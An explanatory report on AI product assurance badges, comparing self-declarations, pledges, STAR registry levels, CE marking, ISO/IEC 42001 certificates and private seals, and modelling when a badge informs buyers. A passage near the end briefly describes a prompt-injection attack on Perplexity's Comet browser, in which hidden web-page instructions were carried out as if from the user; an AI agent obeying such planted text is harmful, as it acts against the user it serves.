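# Self-issued assurance badges on AI products and what makes an assurance claim credible

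## What an assurance claim is and who can make one

An assurance claim is a statement that a product or an organisation meets stated criteria, offered to people who cannot check it themselves. Sellers of artificial intelligence (AI) products make many such claims, for example that a chatbot keeps company data secure, that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, or that a developer manages the risks of its models. The claim often appears to the buyer as a badge, meaning a logo, seal or short phrase on a website, package or contract. Some badges are based on an examination by an outside firm, while others are based on a questionnaire the seller filled in or on the seller's word alone.

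A single web page can mix these. Under "Our accreditations", OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 examination (a US accountant's report on a service company's controls), several international standards on security, privacy and AI management, a payment-card standard, and Level 1 of STAR, a registry of cloud providers. Below the list is a row of five similar-looking badges. The fifth is labelled "Self-Assessment", although OpenAI's text describes its products as "evaluated by" the registry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which runs STAR, a company at Level 1 answers a standard questionnaire about its own controls and submits the answers for publication. Certification by an outside party begins at Level 2.

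Coverage also differs between products. The SOC 2 examination covers OpenAI's programming interface and its business versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated in July, lists eight enterprise products. Two of them, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, fall under only two of the three audit programmes. The table does not include personal ChatGPT accounts.

A company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise can conclude from the product's badges that outsiders examined certain security and privacy controls, and it can ask for the reports. The badges are not evidence that the model answers accurately, treats people fairly or refuses dangerous requests. Only one of them, ISO 42001, is specific to AI, and it covers OpenAI's management system rather than the behaviour of any particular model.

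### Why the buyer cannot simply check

Economists call a product or service a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it and have to take someone's word for it. Buyers can judge a chair by looking at it and a restaurant meal by eating it, but a driver may never find out whether the part a mechanic replaced was faulty.

Users can judge much of what an AI product does from ordinary experience. An office soon learns whether a chatbot drafts decent letters, but safety is harder to judge. A company that has run the chatbot for a year without a data leak cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong or nobody has attacked it, and an employer with a biased hiring tool never meets the applicants it turns away. Developers hold most of the evidence that would settle such questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of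 the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It points out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a safety test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential, and much of it takes an expert to interpret. Developers also keep changing the model and the software around it, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

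*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people cope with this kind of uncertainty. Participants worked through ten rounds of tasks and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were "lemons", the economists' term for bad goods that pass for good ones. Participants who received no information about the systems used AI too little when lemons were few and too much when lemons were common, and they improved only slightly over the rounds. Their choices were easier than those in the market for AI safety because they saw how good a system was after using it, but harder because the simulated market was so large that experience with one system barely helped with the next choice.

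When participants could see each system's accuracy score, but not the quality of its training data, their choices improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The experimenters supplied those scores, but in a real market the seller usually does. Erlei and colleagues note that sellers have reason to reveal what is favourable and hide the rest.

Letting customers check one aspect of a service does not necessarily restore trust either. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a simulated credence-goods market in which language models played both experts and customers. Even when the rules let customers verify which treatment they had received, no customer approached an expert. Most experts had set prices that made skimping more profitable, and customers could see this, but they also avoided an expert whose prices created no such incentive. Models playing a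 stylised game are weak evidence about human buyers, although earlier experiments also found that verifiability often fails to sustain trade.

An outside body with no product to sell might make more credible claims than a company assessing its own product. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Market Development* (2024) suggests that certification could close some of the gaps in buyers' knowledge of AI systems, but concedes that certifiers struggle to gain legitimacy and credibility. The credibility of a particular claim depends on how its issuer put it together.

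### The parts of a claim

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international assurance rules for accountants. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) and the accompanying framework identify five elements of an assurance engagement: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. For a badge on a website, it helps to divide these further, into eight parts.

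The *assertion* is what somebody claims to be true. The *criteria* are the requirements against which the assessor judges it. The choice of criteria matters a great deal, since a vendor that writes its own can always meet them. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) lists five qualities of suitable criteria in *The five elements*: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. "Trustworthy AI" on its own fails at least the test of understandability. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of a group of academics and companies, warns that purchasers will be unable to compare AI certificates until governments settle what certification should achieve.

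*Scope* means the systems, versions, sites and period that the examination covered. *Evidence* is what the assessor looked at, and its strength varies a good deal. The IAASB's list of possible procedures includes inspection, observation, re-performance and inquiry. Rerunning a safety test gives stronger evidence than asking a manager whether it went well. The *assessor* is the person or firm that weighs the evidence and reaches the conclusion.

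The *published mark* condenses all of this into a logo. "ISO 27001 Certified" omits the products covered and the certifier's name. The *reader* who relies on the mark may be a corporate buyer with access to the full report or a casual visitor who sees only the badge.

The last part is the *consequence* if the claim is false. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, specifies that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it, but that body is the vendor when the statement is self-issued.

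DataRobot, another AI company, states in its *Trust Center* that it complies with "international data privacy regulations", and includes the EU AI Act among them. The assertion uses a law as its criteria, but other parts of an assurance claim are missing. DataRobot does not specify there which products it means, what evidence it has or who, if anyone, examined that evidence.

### First, second and third parties

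ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed, and name the resulting statements accordingly.

| Assessor | Name of the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First party: the provider, or someone acting for it and under its control | Declaration | A vendor answers a questionnaire about its own security |
| Second party: a buyer or user, or a body that represents them | No special term | A government purchasing agency tests a bidder's system |
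| Third party: independent of the provider, with no interest as a user | Certification, or accreditation if the subject is itself an assessor | A certifier examines a vendor's security management |

The first-party group includes those who invest in a product or advertise it, so an endorsement from a vendor's financial backer is still a self-declaration. It also includes an outside consultant who carries out an internal audit under the vendor's control, so hiring an outsider does not by itself make an assessment third-party.

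Being a third party is less demanding than many buyers would suppose. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and treat impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate idea. The definition of a third party does not mention payment. The accountants' rules likewise forbid the party responsible for the subject matter to be the assessor, but let it hire the assessor. A certifier that depends on a vendor's fees can therefore be a third party and still have a stake in the result. Independent attestation in the strict sense is more demanding, because the conclusion must come from an assessor with no such stake.

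"Attestation" has two meanings, which vendors' pages tend to confuse. ISO/IEC defines it as issuing any statement, based on a decision after review, that somebody has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements. A vendor can attest to its own product in that sense, and the Cloud Security Alliance describes STAR Level 1 as "self-attestation". Accountants, according to US definitions reproduced by CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, use the word for an engagement in which they report on something another party is responsible for, so nobody can perform one on themselves.

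Certification is third-party by definition, so a company cannot certify its own product. The International Accreditation Forum, then the world association of accreditation bodies, titled a 2017 publication *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing*. The name of a standard does not identify the certifier. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Any certification behind an "ISO certified" badge must therefore come from another body, and the buyer needs to know its name.

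Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or similar body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of assessment. OpenAI's heading "Our accreditations" misuses the term, since the entries beneath it concern OpenAI's own products and systems, not its competence to assess others. The misuse matters because accreditation is the main check on certifiers. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, certifiers decide for themselves whether to seek it. The IAF was stricter and counted a quality-management certificate as genuine only if it came from an accredited body, a position that also suited its members' business. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a certificate from an unaccredited certifier is still a certificate, but no accreditation body has recognized the certifier as competent to issue it.

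### Reasonable and limited assurance

Outside assessors can also be more or less thorough. Accountants recognise two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the assessor accepts.

For *reasonable assurance*, the assessor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. The assessor first learns about the subject and the ways the claim could be materially wrong, then designs procedures to address them. If the resulting evidence is not sufficient, the assessor tries to obtain more. The conclusion is stated positively, as in one of the IAASB's model sentences: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law."

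For *limited assurance*, the assessor accepts a greater risk and does less work. The assessor examines only the areas where a material error is likely, and investigates further only if something looks suspicious. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that on the basis of this work "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. Its value depends on how thorough the work was, and the work can be minimal. The IAASB requires at least an increase in the reader's confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance covers everything from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same conclusion may rest on very different amounts of work.

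OpenAI calls a SOC 2 engagement an examination, the US accountants' term for an engagement that gives reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels. Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because the evidence available to an assessor is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. A self-declaration provides neither level of assurance, however careful the vendor has been, because no separate assessor has reached a conclusion.

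The level describes confidence in the conclusion, not how good the product is. Brundage and colleagues, who propose four levels of their own for frontier AI audits, point out that an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### The rule against certifying one's own goods

US trademark law has a rule against sellers vouching for themselves, but it applies only to certification marks. A certification mark signals that goods or services meet standards set by the mark's owner. The statutory definition, which the United States quotes in WIPO's *Certification and Collective Marks Formalities*, requires that the user be "a person other than its owner". USPTO's *Certification mark applications* gives the example of a dishwasher. The LG logo on the front identifies the brand, while the ENERGY STAR mark beside it means that the Environmental Protection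 Agency, which does not make dishwashers, has certified the machine's energy efficiency.

To register a certification mark, an applicant must declare that it does not produce or market the goods or services that carry the mark, though it may advertise the certification programme and the products that pass. The law firm Finnegan explains that the standards would be less objective if their author also sold goods under them. The applicant must also file a copy of its standards before registration, and it cannot register the same mark as an ordinary trademark for the same goods. Once the mark is registered, the owner may not refuse to certify goods that meet the standards, which prevents it from reserving the mark for businesses it favours.

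An AI developer could not register a "Safe AI" certification mark and put it on its own model, but it could put the same words inside a shield and use the shield as a logo. The logo would be an ordinary trademark, which indicates where a product comes from, so the developer could use it on its own goods without filing any standards. Buyers cannot tell the two kinds of mark apart by appearance, because the USPTO does not require certification marks to have any particular wording or design. Laws against deceptive advertising still apply to the shield, but somebody has to show that it misleads. Even the owner of a genuine certification mark may depend on payments from the companies it certifies, because none of the declarations it must make concerns fees.

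## Badges and certificates on AI products and what stands behind each

The badges AI vendors display in 2026 range from claims that nobody outside the company has checked to certificates from auditors supervised by another body. More outside checking makes a claim more credible, but buyers also need to know what the assessor looked at. Even the more thorough common schemes mostly cover how a company organises its AI work, and few include tests of how a model behaves.

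### Phrases on their own

The simplest assurance claim is a phrase such as "HIPAA compliant", which refers to the US law on the privacy and security of health information. Cloud Security Alliance's *How Organizations Can Lead the Way in Trustworthy AI* (2025) profiles Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, and lists HIPAA among four sets of rules that Zendesk's systems comply with. The claim may be true, but readers cannot tell from the profile which products it covers or who, if anyone, confirmed it.

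The US government does not certify products under HIPAA, so a buyer cannot ask for an official certificate. Compliance also depends on the customer. A hospital that enters patient records into a chatbot generally needs a specific contract with the vendor, and without one it can break the law using the same software that another hospital uses lawfully.

"EU AI Act ready" is even vaguer. Duties under the Act depend on what a system is for, and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. "Ready" has no legal meaning under the Act, so a vendor can use the word after a full internal assessment or after one meeting with a lawyer. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a company's management of AI, does not establish that a product complies with the Act. BSI, the British standards body, sells certification to that standard but cautions that it "does not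 guarantee compliance with any single regulation". AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard deals with an organisation's practices, while the Act targets individual AI systems.

### Pledges and questionnaires

A pledge badge comes from an outside issuer but involves no outside examination. The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that runs the STAR registry, introduced its AI Trustworthy Pledge in 2025. Signatories promise safe and legally compliant systems, transparency, ethical accountability and privacy protection. According to Catteddu (2025), in *The AI Trust Imperative*, a company joins by ticking a box, leaving its contact details and filling in a short form that arrives by email. It then receives a digital badge for its website, and the alliance displays the company's logo. The pledge is free, and signatories need not belong to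 the alliance or have an entry in its registry.

Catteddu, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that the pledge shows the market which organisations are serious, and that each new signatory puts pressure on the others. The pressure would be stronger if outsiders could catch a signatory breaking its word, but a promise to be transparent about AI systems, "fostering trust and clarity", is too general for that.

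Some companies describe the pledge as an achievement. In CIO Influence's *Cobalt Achieves CSA AI Trustworthy Pledge*, a security-testing firm announces a "milestone" that it reached by completing a STAR Level 1 self-assessment. The questionnaire covers the alliance's controls for cloud computing in general, so a reader who takes the announcement as evidence about AI is relying on the firm's own answers about general cloud controls.

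The Cloud Security Alliance also launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire on how its service implements the AI Controls Matrix, the alliance's catalogue of security and governance measures for AI, and the answers go into a public registry. That makes Level 1 more useful than the pledge, since a buyer can compare two vendors' answers, and a customer or former employee who knows an answer is wrong can contradict it. No auditor checks the answers. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* still offers "STAR for AI Level 1 certification", although a self-assessment cannot be a certification in ISO/IEC's sense.

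A language model scores the questionnaire for an additional badge, called Valid-AI-ted. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry*, the service costs $595 but is free for the alliance's corporate members. It includes detailed feedback and up to ten scoring attempts within a year, and submissions that pass earn the badge. Automatic scoring can catch missing or evasive answers, which is useful when many companies fill in forms carelessly, but it does not inspect the systems that the answers describe. A company that fails can try again after improving either its controls or just the wording of its answers.

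### The CE mark

The CE mark on a toy or a phone charger is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. For some products the manufacturer must first bring in an outside assessor, called a notified body, but many products don't require one. The EU AI Act of 2024 extends this system to high-risk AI.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists product laws, and AI can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, such as a medical device.

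Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body, as the European Union confirms in its 2026 amendments to the Act. The provider of a hiring tool or a credit-scoring model checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A biometric provider can also assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU law accepts as a way to comply. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters CE. A buyer who sees no number beside the mark on an Annex III system can conclude that the provider did the assessment.

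For AI inside regulated products, manufacturers follow the procedure in the relevant product law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or the European Commission's equivalent specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Including a high-risk AI component does not in itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. The amendments also stop the Act's requirements from applying directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

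The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities.

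No provider has yet had to apply a CE mark under the AI Act, so the mark on an AI-enabled device sold today almost certainly refers to another law. The absence of a mark will be hard to interpret even after 2027, because a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without further certification as long as its design does not change significantly.

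Once the rules apply, a false CE mark will be riskier for a provider than a false pledge, because authorities will be able to demand documents, inspect premises and order a system off the market. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model. If such a system requires outside assessment, a notified body will carry it out on the Commission's behalf, and the provider will pay for it.

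### The case for self-declaration

There are good reasons to let companies assess their own products in at least some cases, even if the EU's reliance on self-assessment for hiring and credit tools seems lax.

The pledge is free, and automated scoring costs at most $595. For a certificate at STAR Level 2, which involves an outside auditor, the Cloud Security Alliance charges between €600 and €12,000, depending on the number of employees in scope. The auditor charges a separate fee. A start-up with eight employees pays the lowest rate but has very few people to prepare for the audit.

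Self-declaration is also fast. A vendor can revise its statement on the day of a release, while an annual audit may cover a version that customers no longer use. The vendor's engineers know the system better than an outside auditor does, so an honest self-assessment can contain more detail.

Assessors are also scarce. A law requiring outside assessment of every hiring tool would create demand for many qualified assessors, and in 2026 the EU had not finished the standards they would apply. Companies would have to wait, and a large vendor could survive a year's delay more easily than a small one.

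*Self-Regulation under the EU AI Act* makes a related argument, concluding from an analysis of existing trust labels and certificates that they can bring small firms credibility, easier market entry and lower legal risk. These benefits are plausible, but reviewing labels cannot establish how much business they bring in. The argument also applies to labels that involve an outside examination, so it supports cheap assurance more than self-declaration.

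Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms and still require the check. The European Union's amendments let small and mid-sized companies submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Small firms may also meet parts of the quality-management requirements in a simpler way.

The weakness of all these arguments is that self-declaration saves a careless vendor as much time and money as a careful one. It is easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm, or where the vendor publishes answers specific enough for others to check and an authority can punish false ones. The CE system will meet the last of these conditions, at least on paper, while the pledge meets neither.

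### Seals from private firms

Several firms will examine a vendor and license a seal to it for a fee. TrustArc, a privacy-compliance company, issues its seals under the TRUSTe name, which has long appeared on websites and has been much criticised. Its *Responsible AI Certification* lists seven criteria, including reliability, fairness, safety and security, and draws on the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from the OECD and the US standards agency NIST.

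A TrustArc team guides the customer through an assessment and reports the gaps between the customer's practices and the criteria. It then advises on how to close the gaps and can supply templates for missing documents. A customer that passes receives the seal and a "Letter of Attestation" to show to others, and TrustArc reviews it annually.

TrustArc describes the result as third-party assurance, but its staff help to prepare the company that they later certify. A reviewer who has supplied a policy template is badly placed to find fault with the policy. ISO/IEC (2025) forbids certifiers of AI management systems from giving clients company-specific advice or recommending particular solutions. TrustArc runs its own programme, so this rule does not apply to it.

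Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company, offers an AI Trust Mark for AI systems and products that contain them. Samsung was the first company to obtain it. Fernández Peñalver, who leads AI governance at Nemko's digital arm, writes in *The AI Trust Mark* (2026) that the mark combines requirements from the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. She says it demonstrates that a company manages its AI "as responsibly and as trustworthily as possible". That is a very strong conclusion to draw from the assessment she describes, which covers governance processes, risk controls, transparency measures and accountability. A shopper who sees the mark in connection with a television could easily think that Nemko had measured how well the television's AI works.

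TermScout, a company that reviews contracts, certifies AI vendors' contracts, not their AI systems. According to TermScout's *What is the Certify™ AI Badge?*, it examines the clauses that deal with trust, data handling and compliance. The badge can still be useful because customers can enforce a contract, unlike most marketing. For example, if the contract forbids the vendor to train on customers' data, a customer can sue over a breach. But the badge is not evidence that the vendor complies with the contract.

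### Government seals

Government-backed seals are just as varied. South Korea recognises a domestic certification called AI+, which, according to Fernández Peñalver, follows the principles of ISO/IEC 42001. The Korea Standards Association leads the scheme and has also helped Nemko bring its own mark to the Korean market.

Singapore's AI Verify is mainly a testing framework with free software that companies can run on their own systems, though its name sounds like an official verdict. A company that has "used AI Verify" may have produced real test results, which is more than most badges involve, but it may also be the only party that has examined them. Dubai's AI Seal goes to companies rather than products, and the city ranks the holders largely by their contribution to its economy. The seal may help a buyer identify an established supplier, but it provides little evidence about whether the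 supplier's AI is safe.

### How a company obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the leading international AI-specific standard for which companies obtain certificates. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for governing the AI it builds, buys or uses. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) names Anthropic, Zendesk and the customer-service company Sierra as early holders that posted their certificates in its registry.

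The company first sets up the system by adopting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing its risks and deciding how to control them. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses from the standard and explains why it leaves out the others.

The company seeking certification chooses the scope, which may cover every AI product it sells or only one department's work. Readynez, a training company, warns in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation* that a certificate for a narrow advisory service provides no assurance about a wider range of AI products. A buyer therefore has to read the scope on the certificate.

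Next the company hires a certifier, which may or may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Sartoretto (2025) reports in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that MHM Advisory was the first certifier the Standards Council of Canada accredited for this standard. In the same article, Jose Costa, a principal at the firm, warns about cheap certificates from unaccredited competitors. BSI's press release about its own accreditation, published by ITWeb as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, similarly refers to a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers. Both firms sell accredited certification and profit from the warning, but the limited point they make is correct. A buyer can ask which accreditation body supervises the certifier and whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 by name.

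The audit has two stages, according to *ISO 42001 Explained* by DQS, another certifier. In the first, the auditors mainly review documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they look for evidence that the company follows its own procedures, for instance by interviewing staff and sampling records.

The auditors may not see everything. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold any relevant information as confidential, and ISO/IEC mention source code and raw data as examples. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system adequately without that information, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. Otherwise, the company may receive its certificate without showing the auditors its code or training data.

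After a certifier issues a certificate, its auditors normally return every year for a surveillance audit, which checks part of the system, and do a fuller audit after three years. During that time, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope.

### What the certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for a model and no minimum score on a safety test. Suppose a developer learns that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The developer can record the risk, put someone in charge of it, add a warning for users and schedule a review. Auditors might find that the developer followed its procedures, even if the chatbot still gives dangerous advice more often than a competitor's.

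The certificate is still useful, because a company that keeps a list of its AI systems and investigates incidents is more likely to notice a fault than one that does neither. The buyer also learns that somebody is responsible for the risk, but not how large it is.

The Standards Council of Canada encountered this limit in a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. The pilot assessed whole organisations against a draft of the standard and separately reviewed individual AI products. Sartoretto, an adviser at the council, reports as a key lesson that the standard is intentionally general and that, in riskier settings, assessors should combine it with sector-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules. Food safety certification already works this way.

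Every certificate that follows ISO/IEC rules must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. This is meant to prevent the common mistake of reading the certificate as a judgement on a product. A vendor may truthfully announce that it has a certified AI management system, but if it places the badge directly beneath a chatbot's name, many visitors will think the chatbot itself was assessed, and few of them will open the certificate and read the statement.

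Schemes that test the system itself are less common. New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, combines an audit with technical tests and insurance.

### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifiers must now comply with it to offer accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Unaccredited certifiers can ignore it, which is another reason to ask whether a certifier is accredited.

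Much of the document concerns the auditors' qualifications. It requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, and at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. The team leader should normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information-security audits are enough during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication.

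These requirements exclude complete beginners, but they don't guarantee that a team could judge the safety research of a company that builds the most capable models. A single year around AI systems is little preparation for that. ISO/IEC do expect the team as a whole to understand the client's technology, and its members must be able to trace incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

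The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter, though the certifier is still paid by the companies it audits. It may not provide its ISO/IEC 42001 clients with consulting on the management of AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses if it sticks to generic information, and it may point out room for improvement during an audit if it doesn't recommend a specific solution. It may not outsource the certification work, and it must carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue.

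A company can build on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to reach Level 2 of STAR for AI, which requires an outside assessor to also examine the security and governance measures in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. It can also reach Level 2 by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security or a SOC 2 report. The Level 2 criteria are more specific than those of ISO/IEC 42001 alone, but they too are mainly controls that a company puts in place around its AI.

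### The badges compared

The table is ordered roughly from the least outside checking to the most. The last column lists any provisions for withdrawing the badge or certificate, taken from the issuer's own description or the applicable rules.

| Claim or badge | Issuer | Who examines what | Public criteria and report | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HIPAA compliant", "EU AI Act ready" | Vendor | No outsider examines anything | The law is public; no report | Vendor can delete the phrase |
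| AI Trustworthy Pledge | Cloud Security Alliance | No outsider; the company fills in a form | Four principles; no report | No terms given |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Company, through the Cloud Security Alliance's registry | The company answers questions about its own controls | Criteria and answers are public | No terms given |
| Valid-AI-ted | Cloud Security Alliance | Software scores the company's answers | Criteria and answers are public | No terms given |
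| CE mark on most Annex III systems (from December 2027) | Provider | The provider checks its own system and documents | Law is public; technical documentation is for authorities | Authorities can order the system off the market |
| Certify AI Badge | TermScout | The issuer reviews contract clauses | General topics only | No terms given |
| TRUSTe Responsible AI | TrustArc | The issuer assesses the company's AI practices and advises on them | Summary of criteria; the customer receives a letter to show | Annual review, but no terms given |
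| AI Trust Mark | Nemko | The issuer assesses how the company governs an AI system or product | Names of the source frameworks | No terms given |
| ISO/IEC 42001, unaccredited | Certifier | The certifier audits the management system | Standard is on sale; audit report is private | Depends on the certifier |
| ISO/IEC 42001, accredited | Certifier under an accreditation body | The certifier audits the management system, and the accreditation body checks the certifier | Standard is on sale; audit report is private | Certifier can suspend, withdraw or narrow it |
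| STAR for AI Level 2 | Cloud Security Alliance with an outside assessor | The assessor examines AI security controls on top of an existing audit | Criteria and registry entry are public | Underlying certificate can lapse or be lost |

The private firms' contracts with vendors may well include terms for withdrawing a seal. A buyer who cannot read those terms cannot judge how much a vendor risks by letting its standards slip after receiving the seal.

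Public information and outside checking do not always go together. Anyone can read a company's Level 1 answers, but no auditor has tested them. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an accredited auditor has tested the company's management system, though the public sees little more than the certificate. A buyer with enough bargaining power can learn more by asking the vendor for the audit report and the statement of applicability.

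### What developers of AI agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They include chatbots that can act on a user's behalf, web browsers that operate themselves and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The index is based on public information available at the end of 2025, and readers can use it to compare certificates with more direct evidence of safety.

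Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one compliance standard on record, such as SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation for cloud services. Safety evidence was much rarer. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. They could document such testing for only three (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex).

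Staufer and colleagues do not report how many agents had only compliance standards, but they do report that 25 of the 30 agents had a compliance standard and 25 had no published safety results. At least 20 agents therefore had a compliance standard but no published safety results. By the same arithmetic, at least 18 had a compliance standard but no information on third-party testing. For most of these products, a buyer could find a certificate or report about the company's controls but no published result from a safety test of the agent.

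The gap was widest among business platforms. Across eight kinds of safety information, such as risk evaluations, known incidents and outside testing, the researchers found nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 44% for chat agents. They observe that business platforms treat safety mainly as compliance and data security. An agent can keep data secure and still delete the wrong files, though the focus on data is understandable because corporate customers often worry about their own data first.

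These figures measure disclosure, and a developer may run tests it never publishes. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index also leaves out tests of the underlying models. A business platform that runs on Claude or GPT benefits from whatever testing Anthropic or OpenAI did, although those tests may not cover the tools and permissions the platform adds. The researchers found agent-specific safety documents for only four products.

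Testing the agent itself can reveal faults that a review of procedures might miss. In 2025, security researchers found several weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser that carries out tasks by itself. In one kind of attack, an attacker hid instructions in the text of a web page, and the browser could carry them out as if they came from the user. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party testing specific to Comet.

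## When a badge tells a buyer something

A badge is useful to a buyer if safe products are more likely to carry it than unsafe ones. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 products in a market are safe, and 90% of the safe products and 10% of the unsafe ones carry the badge. Then 540 safe products and 40 unsafe ones have it, so a buyer who picks a badged product at random has a 93% chance of getting a safe one, compared with 60% for a buyer who ignores badges.

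More generally, if a share *p* of products is safe, and safe and unsafe products carry the badge at rates *a* and *b*, the chance that a badged product is safe is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table keeps *p* at 60% and varies the other two rates.

| Safe products with the badge (*a*) | Unsafe products with the badge (*b*) | Likelihood ratio (*a*/*b*) | Chance that a badged product is safe | Chance that an unbadged product is safe |
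|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 93% | 14% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 63% | 43% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 43% | 72% |

In the second row, unsafe sellers get the badge almost as easily as safe ones, and a buyer who relies on it gains only three percentage points. A badge that moves from the first row to the second has undergone certification inflation. It looks the same and just as many safe products carry it, but it has lost most of its information. The third row shows adverse selection, in which the badge should deter buyers.

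The likelihood ratio is a quick way to do the same calculation. The odds that a random product is safe are 1.5 to 1, and multiplying them by the ratio of 9 gives 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The ratio describes only the badge, so the buyer still needs a rough estimate of what share of products are safe. If only one in ten were safe, the badge in the first row would raise the chance that a product is safe to just 50%.

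The meaning of a missing badge depends mostly on how many safe sellers have one. In the first row nearly all of them do, so an unbadged product is probably unsafe. But if a new badge is on only 20% of safe products and 1% of unsafe ones, a badged product is 97% likely to be safe, while an unbadged one is still 55% likely to be safe, which is only slightly below average.

Buyers rarely know *a* or *b*, but they can often see how common a badge is, and the more common it is, the less they can learn from it. In the AI Agent Index, 25 of 30 agents had at least one compliance standard on record. If 18 of the 30 were safe (an invented figure) and all 18 had a standard, an agent with a standard would be only 72% likely to be safe. Similarly, Elfenbein and colleagues found that a "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site increased sales most in categories where few other sellers had one.

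### Why sellers of bad products want a badge

The two rates depend on which sellers apply and which applicants the assessor passes. Sellers have a reason to apply because buyers who cannot judge quality will not pay extra for it. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars to show how much this can damage a market.

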